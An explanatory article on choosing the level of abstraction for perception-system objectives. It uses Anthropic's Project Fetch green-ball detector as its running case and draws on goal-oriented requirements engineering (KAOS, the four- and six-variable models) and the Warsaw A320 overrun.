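# Choosing the level of abstraction when specifying objectives for AI-built perception systems

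## What is the level of abstraction of a perception objective?

A perception system is software that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into information about what is present and where. Whoever commissions one has to state what it should detect, which can be done broadly ("whatever the operator wants fetched") or narrowly ("a green ball"). The statement's level of abstraction is how much detail it specifies, on a scale from broad purpose to pixel values. A statement that is too broad gives the builder little to work from, while an overly narrow one can lead to a detector that fails when an irrelevant detail changes. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, has long dealt with this choice. AI models now have to make it too, since they write much of this software.

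Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, met the problem in a warehouse in August 2025. It had asked eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Four of them, picked at random, worked with Claude, and the other four worked without it. First, each team steered its robot with the manufacturer's controller and brought the ball back to a patch of artificial grass. Next, the teams had to connect their own computers to the robot and control it with their own software. Finally, they had to write a program that would find and fetch the ball with nobody steering. The team with Claude used Claude Opus 4.1, according to *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a report on a newer Claude model that attempted most of the same tasks unaided.

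In *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, November 2025), the company arbitrarily assigned the Claude team green as the colour for its robot's decoration and its ball. The team trained a detection algorithm to recognise green balls specifically. The detector worked well in testing, but the robot was "initially flummoxed" when the ball lay on artificial grass, which was also green. Anthropic concluded that the humans had made "a potentially sub-optimal choice about the level at which to specify an objective", and that an AI in the same position would face the same difficulty.

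Anthropic does not name the algorithm, and "trained" could mean that the team fitted a neural network to photographs or merely that it tuned a colour range. Anthropic also does not report the failure rate, whether the robot overlooked the ball or mistook the grass for it, or how the team responded, although by the end of the day the robot could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around. One anecdote about one detector is not enough to estimate how often people pick a level badly, but it is a useful illustration because the irrelevant detail is easy to see.

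### The terms, applied to the case

The objective is what the person commissioning a system wants to be true in the world. In Project Fetch, the objective was for the ball to be back at the robot's base in the warehouse. A specification is any statement of what the system must do that its builder works from. It can be a document, a spoken request, a rule in code, a folder of labelled photographs or a test with a pass mark.

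The ball's green colour was an incidental feature, meaning a property that the target has in the cases at hand but that the objective does not require. Whether a feature is incidental depends on the objective. Two teams shared the warehouse, and if each had been asked to fetch its own ball and leave the other team's alone, colour would have been part of the objective. But Anthropic describes the colour as decoration and the task as fetching a beach ball, so that reading of the task is unlikely.

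Once a detector relies on greenness to find the ball, greenness is also a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the objective is about. Proxies are common in engineering, and many are sound. In *Lab 10*, a university exercise in which students program a small robot dog to follow a ball, the robot judges its distance from the ball by how much of the image the ball fills. If the ball's size is known, the distance follows from geometry. Colour has also worked well as a proxy. Most teams in RoboCup, the robot football competition, used to find the ball by searching the image for orange. The humanoid league's rules for 2015 then required only that the ball be at least half white, on a field with white goalposts. *A Monocular Vision System for Playing Soccer in Low Color Information Environments* (Farazi, Allgeuer and Behnke, 2018) reports that the simple colour methods no longer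 worked effectively. Until then the organisers had in effect guaranteed the link between orange and the ball. The Claude team had no guarantee that its ball would be the only green thing on the floor, and the task had included the patch of grass since the first phase.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, separates a perception task from the component that carries it out. The task is a function *T*: *X* → *Y* that defines the correct output, such as a set of boxes around objects, for every input, such as a camera image. Choosing a level of abstraction means choosing *T*. The component is the software, a second function *C*: *X* → *Y* that approximates *T*.

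The tasks "put a box around every ball" and "put a box around every green ball" have the same correct answers on any image in which the team's ball is the only ball. This includes images taken on the artificial grass, because a green ball on a green mat is still a green ball. Taken literally, the narrower statement covered the situation in which the robot failed, so the fault must lie in *C*. The most likely explanation is that the detector picked out the ball by its colour and so needed a background of some other colour. This is an inference, since Anthropic does not describe the mechanism. It refines the company's verdict by suggesting that naming the colour did damage only by making a detector that relies on colour look like a reasonable way to meet the request.

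### A ladder of statements

The table states the fetching objective at six of the many possible levels, from the broadest to the most concrete. The numbers in the bottom row come from PyImageSearch's *Ball tracking with OpenCV* (2015), a programming tutorial that uses a green ball.

| Statement | What it permits | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Play fetch" | Any object and any method, including a person steering by hand | Coming back with nothing |
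| "Fetch whatever the operator wants fetched" | A ball today, a mug tomorrow | Objects nobody asked for |
| "Find the ball" | Balls of every colour, size and material | Mugs, sticks, other toys |
| "Find the green ball" | Green balls on any surface, in any light | The same ball in red |
| "Find a round green shape" | A melon, a green plate, a traffic light | A green ball half hidden behind a chair |
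| "Find the largest patch of pixels with hue 29 to 64, saturation of at least 86 and brightness of at least 6" | A lawn, a jacket, a houseplant | A green ball whose colour the lighting has pushed out of range |

Each step down to "the green ball" only narrows the target, since every green ball is a ball and every ball is something an operator might want. The next step changes the target, because a round green shape may not be a ball and a real green ball may not look round. The last two statements of the objective describe images, while the earlier ones describe things in the room. A builder who moves from things to images can therefore get both false alarms from green things that are not balls and misses on balls that do not look green enough.

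The tutorial's code shows how this happens. The program shrinks each video frame, blurs it and converts it to a colour coding that separates hue from saturation and brightness. It marks every pixel inside the colour range, removes small specks, takes the largest remaining patch and fits the smallest circle that encloses it. If the radius exceeds ten pixels, the program reports a ball, without checking whether the patch is round. This is quick and reliable with a green ball on a wooden table, and PyImageSearch reports more than 32 frames a second, even with a hand partly covering the ball. On a lawn whose green falls in the same range, the ball and lawn merge into a single patch, and the program draws its circle around both. The tutorial warns that readers will need an object in the same colour range as the one in the demonstration. It is unknown whether the Claude team's detector resembled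 this one.

*Lab 10* also has students build working versions of two higher-level statements. The first uses YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, in a version trained on 80 everyday classes. One of these is "sports ball", which is close to "find the ball" and doesn't mention colour. The second sends the camera image to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text together, along with a free description such as "the red mug", and requests the coordinates of a box. That comes near to "whatever the operator wants fetched". The vision-language model can look for a broader range of objects, but it is slower. On the robot's small processor YOLO handles about four frames a second, while the vision-language model needs roughly three to five seconds per answer, which is slow for a robot chasing a rolling object. Students also ask for objects that are not in the room, to see whether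 the model returns a box anyway.

### Where the level gets fixed

Detecting green balls could have become the objective without anyone on the Claude team explicitly deciding that it should. The prose request, the code, the labelled examples and the test can each set a level of abstraction, and those levels may differ.

Anthropic describes the core task as getting the robot dog to fetch a beach ball. If the teams received it in that form, the request didn't mention colour, and green was added at a lower level of abstraction. With some recent detectors, the request determines more of what is detected, because the user's words are the detector's input. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "red apple" or "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Adding or dropping an adjective immediately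 changes the level of abstraction. The researchers still call the task intrinsically ambiguous: "mouse" may mean an animal or a device, "large" has no agreed threshold, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. To score the model fairly, they collected test annotations from three experts and allowed for several valid interpretations of a phrase.

Code can fix the level of abstraction so that rewording a request doesn't change it. The tutorial sets its colour range in two lines of code, which a user has to edit to find a red ball. In one task of *Lab 10*, a language model maps spoken or typed commands to one of eight classes listed in the program, including "sports ball", "dog" and "backpack". The list is there for safety, so a request for a fire extinguisher fails however clearly the user words it.

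The examples used to train a detector and the tests used to score it fix the level of abstraction of its objective. To train a detector, people draw a box by hand around each object of interest in many images and label it, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its boxes and labels come close to theirs. The usual measure of closeness between two boxes is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together (*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, 2026). To score the detector, engineers run it on images they kept out of training and match its boxes to the hand-drawn ones. An object without a matching box is a miss, and a box without a matching object is a false alarm. The standard score, average precision, combines precision (the share of the model's boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real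 objects it finds) (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025).

This arithmetic does not depend on why a box is in the right place. *Object Recognition*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computer vision, makes the same point about classifiers, which name what an image contains without locating it. A classifier is not penalised for recognising only the head of a dog, or for relying on a background that always accompanies the object. A detector also has to locate the object, which rules out some of these shortcuts but not relying on colour. A detector of green pixels places its box correctly as long as the ball is the only green thing in view.

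The choice of examples therefore amounts to a specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) offers an ideal requirement for a driverless car's perception: it should detect all and only the elements that affect control decisions. It is unclear how to write that requirement in a formal language, so the training data "forms an implicit specification" instead. The data may specify a much less abstract concept than their label suggests. In *Lab 10*, the detector finds a photographed football with a confidence of around 0.8 to 0.9 but misses a clip-art football on a white background, although a person would call both a "sports ball". The exercise attributes this to the model having learned balls in context, on grass and fields and in hands, rather than the general idea of a round thing with pentagons. The Claude team's examples had a similar gap if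 every ball in them was green, because such a set contains no evidence that colour is irrelevant.

When a team considers a system finished once it passes a test, the test sets the objective's level of abstraction. Developers of software built on language models increasingly work this way on purpose. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), they encode requirements as reference datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds, and run these throughout the system's life. Everyone can then inspect and execute the requirement, but it leaves out any distinction the test doesn't cover. If a team's test consists of a hundred photographs of one green ball on bare concrete, a detector of balls, a detector of green balls and a detector of green pixels could all score full marks. The team's only reason to prefer one would be that the green-pixel detector is the quickest to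 write.

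## How do goal models link a broad purpose to a buildable requirement?

An objective can be expressed at different levels of abstraction in a request, a program, a folder of photographs and a test, and often nobody records how the levels relate. A goal model is a diagram that records this, with broad goals at the top and, below each one, the narrower goals that should achieve it, down to statements that a programmer can implement. For example, someone drawing one for a ball detector would have to explain why reporting green things should lead to a ball being brought back.

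The branch of requirements engineering that uses these diagrams took shape around 1990. Axel van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, covers its main methods, including KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), which he developed with colleagues.

### Breaking a goal into subgoals

In the survey, a goal is an objective that the system should achieve. The system includes people and devices as well as software, so a railway's goals range from serving more passengers to delivering an acceleration command on time. Goal refinement connects broad goals to specific ones. An AND-refinement breaks a goal into subgoals that together achieve it, and an OR-refinement offers alternative ways of achieving it.

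According to van Lamsweerde (2003), in slides also titled *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, an AND-refinement of a goal G into subgoals G1 to Gn is complete if

{G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ G

Dom stands for the known properties of the domain, and ⊨ means "entails," so G is true whenever everything on the left is true. If the refinement is incomplete, the subgoals help achieve G but do not guarantee it.

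Checking for completeness can turn up a missing subgoal. In one of the survey's examples, a train on one block of track must eventually reach the next block. Two subgoals come to mind straight away: the train moves on when the signal shows "go", and the signal eventually shows "go". But nothing so far keeps the train on its block until the signal changes. Van Lamsweerde finds the gap by comparing the refinement with a pattern whose completeness is already proven. The pattern breaks the goal P ⇒ ◇Q (whenever P is true, Q will be true at some later time) into three subgoals:

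- P ∧ R ⇒ ◇Q
- P ⇒ ◇R
- P ⇒ P W Q

Here P means the train is on its block, R means the signal shows "go", and Q means the train is on the next block. The missing subgoal, in the last line, is that P stays true unless Q becomes true, so the train waits. A robot that walks to the spot where it last saw a beach ball similarly relies on the ball not having rolled away.

Alternative subgoals are easy to confuse with subgoals for different cases. In the slides' library example, a library could supply books on paper or electronically. Either would do, so this is an OR-refinement. The library also needs to lend a copy when one is available and to have one due back soon when none is. These subgoals cover different cases and the library needs both, so this is an AND-refinement.

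### Asking why and how

People rarely state their goals from the top down. They might begin with a technical detail, a complaint about the current system or a vague ambition. Van Lamsweerde recommends building the rest of the goal graph by asking "why?" about a goal to find the broader goal it serves, and "how?" to find its subgoals.

The survey applies this to a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area. The project's documents included the goal that trains never enter a closed gate. Asking why led to a broader goal, that no train should be on a track switch set to the wrong position. That goal also requires the gate to be closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position, a subgoal missing from the initial set. Stopping at every closed gate does not protect a train if the gate in front of a misaligned switch is open.

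The same two questions, "why?" and "how?", work on "find the green ball". Asking why the robot should find a green ball gives the broader goal, which is to find the ball it has to fetch. Asking how to find that ball gives several answers, and colour is only one of them. A builder who asks only "how?" goes straight from the green ball to a range of hues and doesn't consider the alternatives.

Refinement stops when a single agent can take responsibility for each remaining subgoal. An agent is any active part of the system, such as a person, a device or a program. A subgoal assigned to the software being built is a requirement, while one assigned to an agent in the environment is an expectation, which the software cannot enforce. (The 2001 survey calls it an assumption, but later texts use "expectation".) In van Lamsweerde's railway example, keeping the doors closed while the train is moving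 is a requirement, and passengers getting in when the doors open is an expectation. The agent must also be capable of achieving its subgoal, which for software depends on what its sensors can observe.

Asking why has no equally obvious stopping point. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate this with the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement might concern the turnstile, the admission of visitors or the zoo's profits. If it concerns profits, the developers could legitimately recommend selling the zoo for its land. Jackson and Zave set a limit by listing the events that the requirement may mention, such as a visitor pushing the barrier or inserting a coin. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives the more general rule that the agents in the system must together be able to achieve the highest goal. For example,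 a robot, its software and its operator can get a ball back to a patch of grass, but they can't guarantee that the operator enjoys the afternoon.

### What the specification relies on

The argument that a specification will deliver what the customer wants has a compact form:

D, S ⊨ R

The letters correspond to definitions in a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces. R is the requirements, which are what the customer wants to be true in the environment. KAOS would call these goals. S is the specification, in the narrow sense of a statement about the machine that a programmer can implement directly. D is the domain assumptions, which describe the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. The formula means that if the domain assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, the requirements will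 be true too. KAOS splits D into expectations placed on particular agents and properties of the domain.

Jackson (1997) gives a lift as an example in *The meaning of requirements*. The requirement is that the lift car rises to a floor and stops there. The specification is that the machine starts the motor upwards, waits for the floor's sensor to come on and then switches the motor off. In this environment, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let it rise 12 inches instead, the same program would leave it 3.75 inches too high. The program would still meet its specification, but the domain assumption about how far the car rises after the motor stops would be false.

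Van Lamsweerde gives an example closer to the green ball. A car's software is supposed to release the handbrake when the driver wants to start moving. It cannot detect that intention, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, and the brake comes off although nobody wants to drive away. Engine speed is a proxy for the driver's intention, as greenness is for the ball, and both proxies depend on assumptions about the surroundings that can be false.

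The survey adds the condition that the statements on the left of the formula must not contradict one another. A contradiction entails every statement, so contradictory assumptions would "prove" that any program brings back the ball.

### A goal graph for fetching the ball

The graph below applies KAOS to the fetching task. It is one of many possible graphs, and Anthropic does not report that either team drew such a graph.

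- The ball is back on the patch of grass. This goal has an AND-refinement into four subgoals:
  - The control program has the position of the ball to be fetched. This subgoal has an OR-refinement into three branches:
    - By colour: the detector reports the position of the largest green patch in the image (requirement). Domain assumption: the ball is the largest green thing in view, and its colour stands out from whatever is behind it.
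    - By object category: the detector reports the position of any ball (requirement). Domain assumption: there is only one ball in view, and it looks enough like the balls in the training examples, in surroundings enough like theirs.
    - By operator designation: the operator describes or points to an object (expectation), and the detector reports its position (requirement). Domain assumption: the description fits exactly one object in view.
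  - The robot walks to that position (requirement on the control program).
  - The robot pushes the ball to the patch of grass (requirement on the control program).
  - Nobody moves the ball before the robot reaches it (expectation of the people in the warehouse).

The control program also needs the location of the grass, which a fuller graph would include. Its walking and pushing requirements rely on further assumptions, such as a floor suited to the robot's legs.

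In the colour branch, the domain assumption that the ball stands out from its background conflicts with the top-level goal, which is for the ball to lie on green grass. Carrying out the task makes the assumption false, because a large green area comes into view behind the ball as the robot brings it to the grass. This would not matter to a robot that no longer needed to see the ball on the last stretch, but it would matter to one that lost the ball near the grass or had to pick it up from there. The formula's ban on contradictions would expose the problem, provided that someone had written down both the assumption and the fact that the grass is green.

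The category branch doesn't have this conflict, but a detector of balls in general could send the robot after the wrong ball if both teams' balls were in view. Moving up a level of abstraction therefore replaces one domain assumption with another, and which is safer depends on the room where the robot operates.

Operator designation moves part of the work from the software to a person. Van Lamsweerde describes handbrake alternatives that also divide the work differently between driver and software: the driver could press a button, give a spoken command or leave the software to infer the intention. Nobody was allowed to steer the robot in the last phase of Project Fetch, so operator designation would be permissible only if naming the object at the start did not count as steering.

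Someone can also take responsibility for making a domain assumption true. Van Lamsweerde separates expectations, which prescribe how people or devices should behave, from domain hypotheses, which describe the world. "There is nothing else green on the floor" is a hypothesis, but "the staff keep green objects off the floor" is an expectation and could go into a written procedure. RoboCup's organisers in effect took on this kind of responsibility when they supplied an orange ball. The warehouse staff could have cleared away a green jacket, but the grass was part of the task.

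A team could instead keep the colour detector for bare floor and add a second method for grass. That would be an AND-refinement by case, because the system would need both methods. The software would also have to determine which case applied, a further subgoal that could fail at the edge of the patch.

### Overspecification and implementation bias

Overspecification is stating a feature of one possible solution as if the problem required it. *The seven sins of a specifier* (Meyer, 1985) lists it alongside faults such as ambiguity, contradiction and silence (leaving out a feature of the problem). "Find the green ball" is overspecified if the objective is to fetch the ball and "green" is there only because colour is an easy way to find it. The request is also partly silent, since it does not mention the grass.

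Van Lamsweerde's slides list nine kinds of deficiency in requirements and mark four of them as critical errors: incompleteness, inconsistency, inadequacy and ambiguity. Overspecification is on the list but isn't marked as critical. This ranking makes sense when overspecification only prevents the builder from choosing a better design. For example, a customer who insists on a particular database may get a system that is slower but still works. But overspecification can make the system fail when the prescribed solution works only under a domain assumption that nobody has checked.

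The survey offers a test for irrelevant requirements, which it credits to Yue. A requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. An instruction to report the ball's exact shade would fail, because no step of fetching depends on the shade. The colour rule passes if the team has chosen the colour branch, because the proof that the program has the ball's position then relies on the ball being green. In the category branch, the proof does not use the rule, so the rule would fail. The test can therefore find details that serve no purpose within a design, but it cannot show that a different design would make a detail unnecessary.

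A related fault is implementation bias, where a requirement specifies more about the inside of the machine than is needed to get the desired effects on the world. Zave recalls that this was one of the problems that puzzled the two researchers when they began to work on requirements. They eventually concluded that requirements should be solely about the environment. This rules out requiring the program to find pixels within a certain range of hues, because the customer's wish is about a room, not an image. It allows "find the green ball", since the ball in the room is green. A statement can therefore be free of implementation bias and still be overspecified, which is one reason reviewers who would reject the hue range can miss the problem with "green".

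Both faults depend on a distinction between the problem and its solution, or between what a system does and how it does it. In *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (2018), Meyer describes requirements engineering as the study of what software should do, independently of how. Jackson and Zave cite a common objection, that "one person's what is another's how". Even the ball is a detail of one possible solution for someone who wants a pet entertained, while "green" is essential for someone sorting balls by colour. A requirement is therefore overspecified only relative to a chosen top goal, so the person commissioning the system has to state that goal.

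### Choosing a branch

The stopping rule assigns responsibility, but it does not identify the right OR-branch. Every branch of the graph above, including the colour branch, ends in subgoals that a single agent could take on. Someone could follow the rule, assign the colour rule to the detector, and still end up with a robot that loses the ball on the grass. Van Lamsweerde acknowledged in 2001 that choosing between alternative refinements was "by and large an open problem". In the survey, he suggests favouring alternatives with less critical obstacles, but this requires someone to have searched the graph for obstacles first.

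The NFR framework deals with non-functional requirements, such as speed, cost and reliability. These are often soft goals, with no clear point at which the system has achieved them. The framework records whether each alternative helps or hurts each soft goal, and works upwards through the graph to label the broader goals as satisfied well enough, denied, conflicting or undetermined. For the ball, the colour branch helps with speed and programming effort, but hurts the robot's ability to cope with new surroundings. Designation through a vision-language model has roughly the opposite effects, since the one in *Lab 10* answers slowly.

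This makes the trade-off explicit, but the result depends on which soft goals the team lists. A team that doesn't think of unfamiliar backgrounds will list only speed and effort, find that colour is best for both, and choose the colour branch, which the framework will seem to justify.

The i* framework adds a map of who depends on whom. One agent may depend on another to achieve a goal, perform a task or supply a resource, and analysts use the map to check whether an agent's plan is viable. An operator has a goal dependency if they rely on the robot to bring back the ball, and a task dependency if they rely on it to search for green patches. In the second case, the robot can perform the task perfectly and still disappoint the operator by returning without the ball. The framework helps analysts see which dependency the operator has specified, but it doesn't determine which one is right.

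It is uncertain how much these methods help in practice. Van Lamsweerde reports that KAOS had been used in 11 industrial projects by 2001, including an air traffic control application and a management system for a hospital emergency service. One project, a copyright system for a publisher of cartoon strips, had a model with 65 goals and 11 agents, and the resulting document was 115 pages long. The survey describes clear benefits, such as more readable requirements documents and better discussions with decision makers. But it is the developers' own account, and it does not compare these projects with similar ones that did not use goal models. A document of that size would also be too long for a detector that a team has to build in a day, though a graph of ten goals would fit on one page.

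### When data limit the refinement

Classical KAOS lets analysts refine goals without asking what data exist. In *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026) found that this is a problem for software that learns from examples. They had applied the method to a system meant to help investigators at a British law enforcement agency identify suspects in online child sexual abuse. The system analysed text, such as chat logs and forum posts, rather than images, but it raised the same question of how finely to divide what the software should recognise.

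The researchers interviewed eleven investigators and formulated 557 distinct goals, of which 499 were functional. They classified 203 of the functional goals as assumptions about the environment. After discussing the other 296, they kept 30 as requirements for a prototype. They assigned 15 of these to machine-learning models, 13 to ordinary software and two to the investigators, so relatively little of what the investigators wanted became a task for a learned model.

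The available data largely determined which goals the team could assign to a model. The team had four text datasets, with 339 cases and more than 5,000 pages, in which specialists had labelled passages using 636 behavioural codes and 173 linguistic ones. If a goal had no suitable labels, the team could not assign it to a model and had to extend the labelling, ask for more data, change the goal or drop it. Even when a goal had labels, the assignment was provisional because the trained model might perform too poorly. In classical KAOS, the stopping rule depends on what an agent can observe and control, but here it also depended on what a model could learn from the available examples.

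Learned models also weaken the link between specification and requirements. Alrajeh and colleagues specified minimum scores instead of a guarantee, for instance a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85. A model that reaches these scores can still fail to detect its target in a particular case, so D, S ⊨ R no longer strictly holds. Van Lamsweerde had noted that satisfaction arguments become much more complicated when requirements are probabilistic, and that there was little support for handling them. Relying on a minimum score also adds a domain assumption, that the cases in use resemble those in the test. A ball detector with a recall of 0.99 on bare concrete may have a much lower recall on grass.

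Alrajeh and colleagues report that a key difficulty was choosing the right level of refinement, a problem they call the "granularity gap". Abstract phrases such as "high harm" meant different things to different investigators and could not be matched to anything in the data. Very narrow categories had too few positive examples to train a reliable model, while very broad ones produced large, mixed datasets that were hard for models to learn from and for investigators to trust. They narrowed the gap by trial and error, going back and forth between the goals, the labels and early results. In some cases they merged fine-grained codes into broader ones, which gave the models more examples and improved their performance.

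The study covers one agency and doesn't compare it with a project run differently, so it cannot show that KAOS led to a better system. It does show that a team's data may not support the level of abstraction the team wants. If the Claude team had only photographs of its own green ball, it could have written "find any ball" at the top of its graph, but to build that branch it would have needed pictures of other balls or a detector already trained on them.

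## How does a goal about the world become a rule about sensor data?

A ball-fetching robot's software only receives numbers from a camera and sends numbers to motors. Someone therefore has to turn the goal about a ball into a rule about those numbers, and every such rule relies on a proxy.

### What software can observe and control

Software and its environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. A lift's controller shares the floor sensors and the motor switch with the lift shaft, but not the position of the car. Customers usually care about things further from the machine, such as whether the car stops level with the floor. Jackson and Zave therefore let a specification mention only shared phenomena, and constrain only those the machine controls. Under that rule, a specification for a ball detector can refer to pixel values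 but not to balls.

Sometimes no proxy exists. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Conventional lifts cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program could do this without extra equipment. In other cases a proxy exists but measures the wrong thing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator depended on the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not on the valve's position. Jackson counts this among the causes of the accident.

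Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, give an exact test of whether an agent can take responsibility for a goal. A goal allows some histories of the world (sequences of states) and rules out others. An agent's program also makes only some sequences possible, and these are its runs. The agent can realise the goal if some program for it satisfies

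RUN(agent) = HIST(goal)

so that its possible runs are exactly the histories that the goal allows.

The equality rules out trivial solutions. Suppose a mine pump's controller must keep the pump on whenever the water is high, but cannot read the water level. It could comply by never switching the pump off. The definition excludes this solution because the goal also allows the pump to be off when the water is low. Under a weaker definition, a detector could meet the goal "report the ball whenever it is in view" by reporting a ball in every frame.

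Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that an agent cannot realise a goal if and only if at least one of five conditions holds:

- The goal refers to something the agent cannot monitor.
- The goal constrains something the agent cannot control.
- The goal makes the agent's present action depend on future events.
- Circumstances outside the agent's control can make the goal impossible.
- The goal has no deadline, so the agent could postpone it for ever.

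"Fetch the ball" meets several of these conditions. The software cannot monitor the ball, someone might lock the ball in a cupboard, and the request sets no time limit. The lack of monitorability forces a builder to choose a proxy.

### From four variables to six

The four-variable model describes the route from the world through the software and back. Parnas and Madey (1995) presented it in *Functional documents for computer systems*, which argues for describing computer systems with mathematical relations, as other engineers describe their designs. Monitored variables are quantities in the environment that the system tracks, and controlled variables are those it influences. The other two variables, the input data that the software receives and the output data that it produces, lie between them.

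*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a system in which input devices relate monitored variables to input data, software relates input data to output data, and output devices relate output data to controlled variables. The requirements are a desired relation between the monitored and controlled variables. The devices and software together must bring about this relation, with the help of natural relations such as the laws of motion.

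Van Lamsweerde applies the model to train doors. The requirement is TrainMoving ⇒ DoorsClosed, but the software can observe neither fact, so its specification is measuredSpeed ≠ 0 ⇒ doorsState = 'closed'. The specification matches the requirement only if TrainMoving ⇔ measuredSpeed ≠ 0. The doors must also actually be closed when doorsState = 'closed', but a jammed door can stay open after the software has set that state.

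The quantity a device monitors is often only an estimate of the one people care about. Ulfat-Bunyadi, Gol Mohammadi and Heisel (2018), in *Supporting the Systematic Goal Refinement in KAOS using the Six-Variable Model*, therefore use a model with two more variables. These are the quantities the customer wanted the system to observe and influence, before anyone chose the sensors and motors.

| Variable | Meaning | In the ball-fetching robot |
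|---|---|---|
| Referenced (r) | What the system should ideally observe | The position of the ball |
| Monitored (m) | What the sensor responds to | Light from objects in front of the camera |
| Input (i) | Data the software receives | Pixel values |
| Output (o) | Data the software produces | Motor commands |
| Controlled (c) | What the motors change | The movement of the robot's legs |
| Desired (d) | What the system should ideally influence | Where the ball ends up |

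Each gap in the table needs its own statement. The monitored quantity must reflect the referenced one, the input must correspond to the monitored quantity, the software must compute the right output, the motors must carry it out, and their movement must have the desired effect. Only the third statement is a requirement on the software. In the four-variable model, a builder can put "light from green surfaces" in the monitored column without ever stating how that light relates to a ball.

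Ulfat-Bunyadi and her colleagues illustrate this with a cruise control that slows for a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The vehicle's lane is the referenced variable, but the radar measures only speed, distance and sideways offset. The software predicts its own car's course from the steering angle, wheel speed, yaw rate (how fast the car is turning) and lateral acceleration, and compares that course with the radar's offset. It therefore uses "on the predicted course" as a substitute for "in the same lane", but a vehicle can meet one condition and not the other where a road starts to bend.

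### Replacing what the agent cannot monitor

Letier and van Lamsweerde offer a catalogue of tactics for goals that an agent cannot realise. For a quantity m that the agent cannot monitor, the main tactic is to find an "image" of it, im, that the agent can monitor. The original goal then splits into two subgoals. One is the same goal with im in place of m. The other is an accuracy goal, which ties the image to the world:

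□(im = m)

The square means "always". If the image is a different kind of thing from the original, the accuracy goal instead equates two statements, q(im) ⇔ p(m), so that q is true of the image exactly when the corresponding p is true of the world.

If the image comes from a sensor, the analyst adds the sensor to the model as an agent responsible for the accuracy goal. The image may also be a record inside the software, which Letier and van Lamsweerde call a tracking object. In their hospital example, an alarm must sound when a patient's pulse leaves the safe range. The software keeps a record of each patient, and the goal splits into three: every patient has exactly one record; the record matches the patient's pulse, safe range and bed number; and the alarm sounds when the recorded pulse leaves the recorded range. A robot that remembers where it last saw the ball keeps the same kind of record.

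People can also take responsibility for accuracy. In a model of the London ambulance service, the control assistants who answer emergency calls must record each incident's location correctly, because the dispatching software receives only the form they fill in. Responsibility for reporting the ambulances' locations accurately could be given to the crews, the radio operators or an automatic tracking system, among others.

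Perfect accuracy is rarely possible, so the catalogue allows accuracy goals with tolerances and delays. For example, a robot could work with a ball position that is half a second old and correct to within ten centimetres. A tester can measure the system against these figures, whereas "accurate" alone is too vague to test.

### The Warsaw overrun

The textbook example of an accuracy assumption that failed concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and is dangerous in flight. Letier and van Lamsweerde begin with the goal

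MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

where ○ means "in the next state". The autopilot cannot monitor whether the plane is moving on the runway. They apply their tactics twice and leave it responsible for

WheelPulsesOn ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

The substitution depends on a chain of equivalences:

MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning ⇔ WheelPulsesOn

A wheel sensor can be responsible for the second link. The first link is an assumption about the environment, and no agent is responsible for it. Letier and van Lamsweerde point out that this assumption is too strong, because a plane can aquaplane on a wet runway, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning.

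Easterbrook, who credits the example to Jackson, connects it with Lufthansa flight 2904. On 14 September 1993 this Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The accident supports the general lesson, but the aircraft's actual logic was more complicated than the textbook chain. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the three braking devices had different conditions:

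| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed on both main landing gears above 80% of a computed reference speed |

(Elsewhere the same report gives 72 knots as the condition for the brakes.) Wheel rotation therefore had no part in enabling reverse thrust. The chain for the reversers was closer to

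MovingOnRunway ⇔ BothShockAbsorbersCompressed ⇔ BothSwitchesClosed

and its first link assumes that an aircraft on the runway rests heavily on both legs. Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.

Flight 2904 did not rest heavily on both legs when it first touched down. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached fast, passing 50 feet at almost 30 knots above the recommended 130. They also had a strong tailwind. They banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more.

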